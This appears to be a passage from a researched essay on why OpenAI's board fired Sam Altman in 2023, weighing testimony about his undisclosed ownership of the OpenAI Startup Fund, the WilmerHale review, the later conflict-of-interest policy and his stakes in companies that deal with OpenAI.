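Lawyers asked Sutskever about several episodes in the memo, including what Altman had told Murati about a safety review and the conflicting things Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague about how the company would be run. None of these episodes involved the fund. The memo may mention the fund on a page the lawyers skipped, but nothing in this testimony suggests that Sutskever cared much about it.

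D'Angelo is the most likely connection between the fund and the memo. His email had led the board to discover Altman's ownership, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo was most likely the one who asked him to write the memo. Having recently learned something important by accident, D'Angelo could well have started asking colleagues for screenshots. But that is a guess about his motives, and Sutskever couldn't remember when D'Angelo asked him.

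### McCauley's six incidents

In her podcast interview, Toner mentioned the fund as one of several examples of Altman keeping information from the board. The headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) used a different example, that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

Tasha McCauley, who had joined the board in November 2018, answered questions about the firing under oath. In an exchange that Heath reproduces, a lawyer put six incidents to her in turn and asked whether each was among those behind the decision:

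- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that the safety board, a joint committee with Microsoft, had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
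- He misrepresented the legal department as having told him that GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the safety board's review.

McCauley said yes to all six, though her answer to the first was more guarded. She said the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns", but she did not say Altman was to blame.

The fund isn't on this list, which is some evidence that it was not a main reason. That evidence is limited because McCauley was confirming a lawyer's examples, and nobody in the published exchange asked her whether anything was missing. The list may also be incomplete, since Heath describes "at least six" incidents and the court has released only parts of McCauley's deposition.

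McCauley's questioner was probably acting for Musk, whose lawsuit accused Altman of enriching himself. A venture fund that Altman owned without telling the board would have helped that case, so its absence here is a little surprising. Perhaps the lawyers were satisfied with what Toner had said about the fund, or McCauley discussed it in a part that remains sealed.

The fund resembles the incidents on the list. In five of the six, Altman told the board or a colleague something untrue or left something out. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports, for example, that Toner later learned the committee had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements. A director keeping track of such incidents could easily have added the fund to the list.

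Jurors watched parts of McCauley's deposition on 7 May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. She also said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Not disclosing the fund could fall under more than one of these concerns, but the newspaper doesn't report her mentioning it.

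### Accounts that give the fund more weight

Hagey's reporting is the main support for the view that the fund was central to the firing. Two summaries of the same Hagey excerpt give the fund different weight. Writing for Futurism, Al-Sibai traces the root of the firing to the chance discovery in summer 2023, but also cites power struggles and an alleged pattern of untruths. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* mentions the fund only after the GPT-4 approvals and the test in India.

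Al-Sibai's version is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony, at least if "root" means the original cause. But the discovery could have been the point when the independent directors stopped giving Altman the benefit of the doubt. That would make it important to three of the four votes and would fit with Toner raising it both on the podcast and under oath.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman's finances more generally had worried the directors. In a letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) quotes the newspaper on how "little they knew about" his personal investments and whether these posed conflicts. The committee treats this as the reason the board asked him to leave. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarizes the same report more cautiously, attributing the worry to only some of those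 who voted to remove him.

OpenAI says Altman had no money in the fund, and his personal investments are a broader subject. But a director who learned by chance that he owned a venture fund with OpenAI's name on it would have had good reason to wonder what else he owned. The fund may have mattered more as a sign of how little the board knew than for what he could gain from it.

The evidence best supports the view that the fund contributed to the firing, and that it mattered more to the independent directors than to Sutskever. The board could probably have made the same statement about Altman's candour even if the fund had never existed.

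### What WilmerHale was asked to find out

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board set up a committee to oversee a review of the firing. Its two members were Bret Taylor, the board's new chair and a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

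OpenAI announced the outcome three months later, on 8 March 2024. The lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and at others they came across.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing. In its view, the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". WilmerHale thus found that the directors meant what they wrote, but this doesn't establish that they were right about Altman's candour.

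The lawyers also criticised the board for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's testimony supports this. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested people the directors might talk to, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about contacting them.

According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers also found that the firing was not caused by worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. This seems to conflict with McCauley's six incidents, four of which concern safety reviews or product releases. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman told them about the reviews and were not particularly worried that the products were dangerous.

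The directors' concerns about the fund don't clearly fall under any of the causes WilmerHale ruled out. The fund was a separate business, so its ownership was not really a matter of OpenAI's finances. The directors did worry about fairness to OpenAI's investors, but that is different from a concern about what OpenAI had told those investors. A complaint that Altman had hidden his ownership from the board would belong under the breakdown in trust, the cause WilmerHale accepted.

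OpenAI does not mention the fund in the announcement or the summary. The lawyers reviewed 30,000 documents and interviewed former directors, so they very probably came across it, especially if the documents included D'Angelo's emails. It is not public whether they asked if Altman should have told the board, or what they concluded.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted "within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Both sides can accept this finding because it leaves open whether firing him was a good decision.

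David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took a stricter view as a witness at the 2026 trial. According to The Mendocino Voice, he said it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that the facts they gave him were true.

Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse Altman's rehiring, and the board expressed full confidence in him. Taylor called the conclusion unanimous. The only other board member before three new ones joined that day was D'Angelo, who had asked about the fund and voted to fire Altman, so D'Angelo apparently now supported him. He may have decided that the fund had an innocent explanation. He had also seen what happened to OpenAI when the board fired Altman, which was reason enough not to fire him again.

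### The new conflict-of-interest policy

OpenAI announced several governance changes along with the review, including new board committees and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. Another change, listed as "Strengthening OpenAI's Conflict of Interest Policy", bears directly on the fund. The announcement includes neither the policy's text nor an explanation of what was weak about the old one.

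The new board also created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, according to the Journal report that the House Oversight Committee quotes. Business Today reports that OpenAI never made the details of these safeguards public. When a lawyer asked Altman in his deposition which of his companies had done business with OpenAI, he said a "conflicts committee" kept track and could provide the list.

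Three weeks after the announcement, the fund's managers filed the form showing that Ian Hathaway had taken control. The new policy may have forced Altman to give up the fund. The order of events is consistent with this, since OpenAI had told Axios in February that a new board had to be in place before it changed the arrangement, and the board expanded on 8 March.

OpenAI did not connect the review to the transfer, either when it announced the review or when it explained the transfer. Hathaway was signing for the fund's new vehicles before the review ended, and many advisers file their annual update in late March anyway. The review may have sped up a change already under way, or it may have had nothing to do with it.

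### The dispute over the review

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had never produced a written report. Earlier coverage had assumed one existed. For example, OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) says the lawyers submitted a report that OpenAI chose not to publish.

OpenAI's wording is compatible with the New Yorker's account. The company wrote that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and that the committee released a summary of the findings. It did not mention a written report.

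Delivering findings orally can be an ordinary precaution, since opponents in a lawsuit may demand a written report, and Musk had sued OpenAI the week before the review ended. But it leaves outsiders with nothing to check the summary against. If the lawyers reached a view on the fund, it may exist only in their notes and in the memories of the people they briefed.

McCauley had doubts about the committee itself. She testified that Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the firing, and that she wasn't sure Taylor could make disinterested decisions about Altman. She said she was trying to remember, but that Taylor may have raised the problem himself when D'Angelo interviewed him for the board, by saying he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him.

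The terms of Altman's return add to the concern. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports his testimony that he would come back only if a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me" replaced the old one. Taylor and Summers joined the board under that settlement and then oversaw the inquiry into whether the old board had been right. A finding against Altman would have undone the deal that put them on the board, though this doesn't show that they influenced the findings, some of which favoured the old board.

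Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either man. WilmerHale interviewed him, but he felt too removed from the process to judge the investigation.

Taylor and Summers defended their position in The Economist at the end of May 2024, days after Toner and McCauley had argued there that OpenAI could not be trusted to govern itself. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the firing, and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of working with the company. That is useful evidence about how he treated the new board, but it has little bearing on the fund, because by then the press had reported his ownership and he had given it up.

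Altman's explanation of the firing is close to WilmerHale's. At the trial he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. If Toner's account is right, "miscommunication" understates the problem with the fund, because the directors complained that he had not communicated at all.

### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

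By 2026 the argument about Altman's conflicts had moved from the fund to his own investments. A document shown at the trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), they included $1.7 billion in Helion and $633 million in Stripe. His stake in Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was worth only $3.2 million.

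According to GeekWire, when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman what recusing himself had meant in OpenAI's dealings with Helion, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under that definition, he could still have considerable influence before those stages. Reuters reports that Altman asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He also took part in negotiating a $200 million data deal with Reddit while he held a large stake in Reddit. He said the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter, and that the board would approve any final terms.

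The House Oversight Committee cites reporting that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. He owns about a third of Helion, so on paper his stake would have grown from $1.7 billion to more than $11 billion. The committee asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies going back to 2015, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's documents before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for that sale. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expects the sale to bring closer scrutiny of deals like the Helion proposal.

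Altman doesn't dispute that he has a financial interest in Helion, Stripe and Cerebras, but says he disclosed it and stepped aside. He denies having had any financial interest in the fund, and a policy that covers only financial interests would not have required him to disclose that he controlled the fund.
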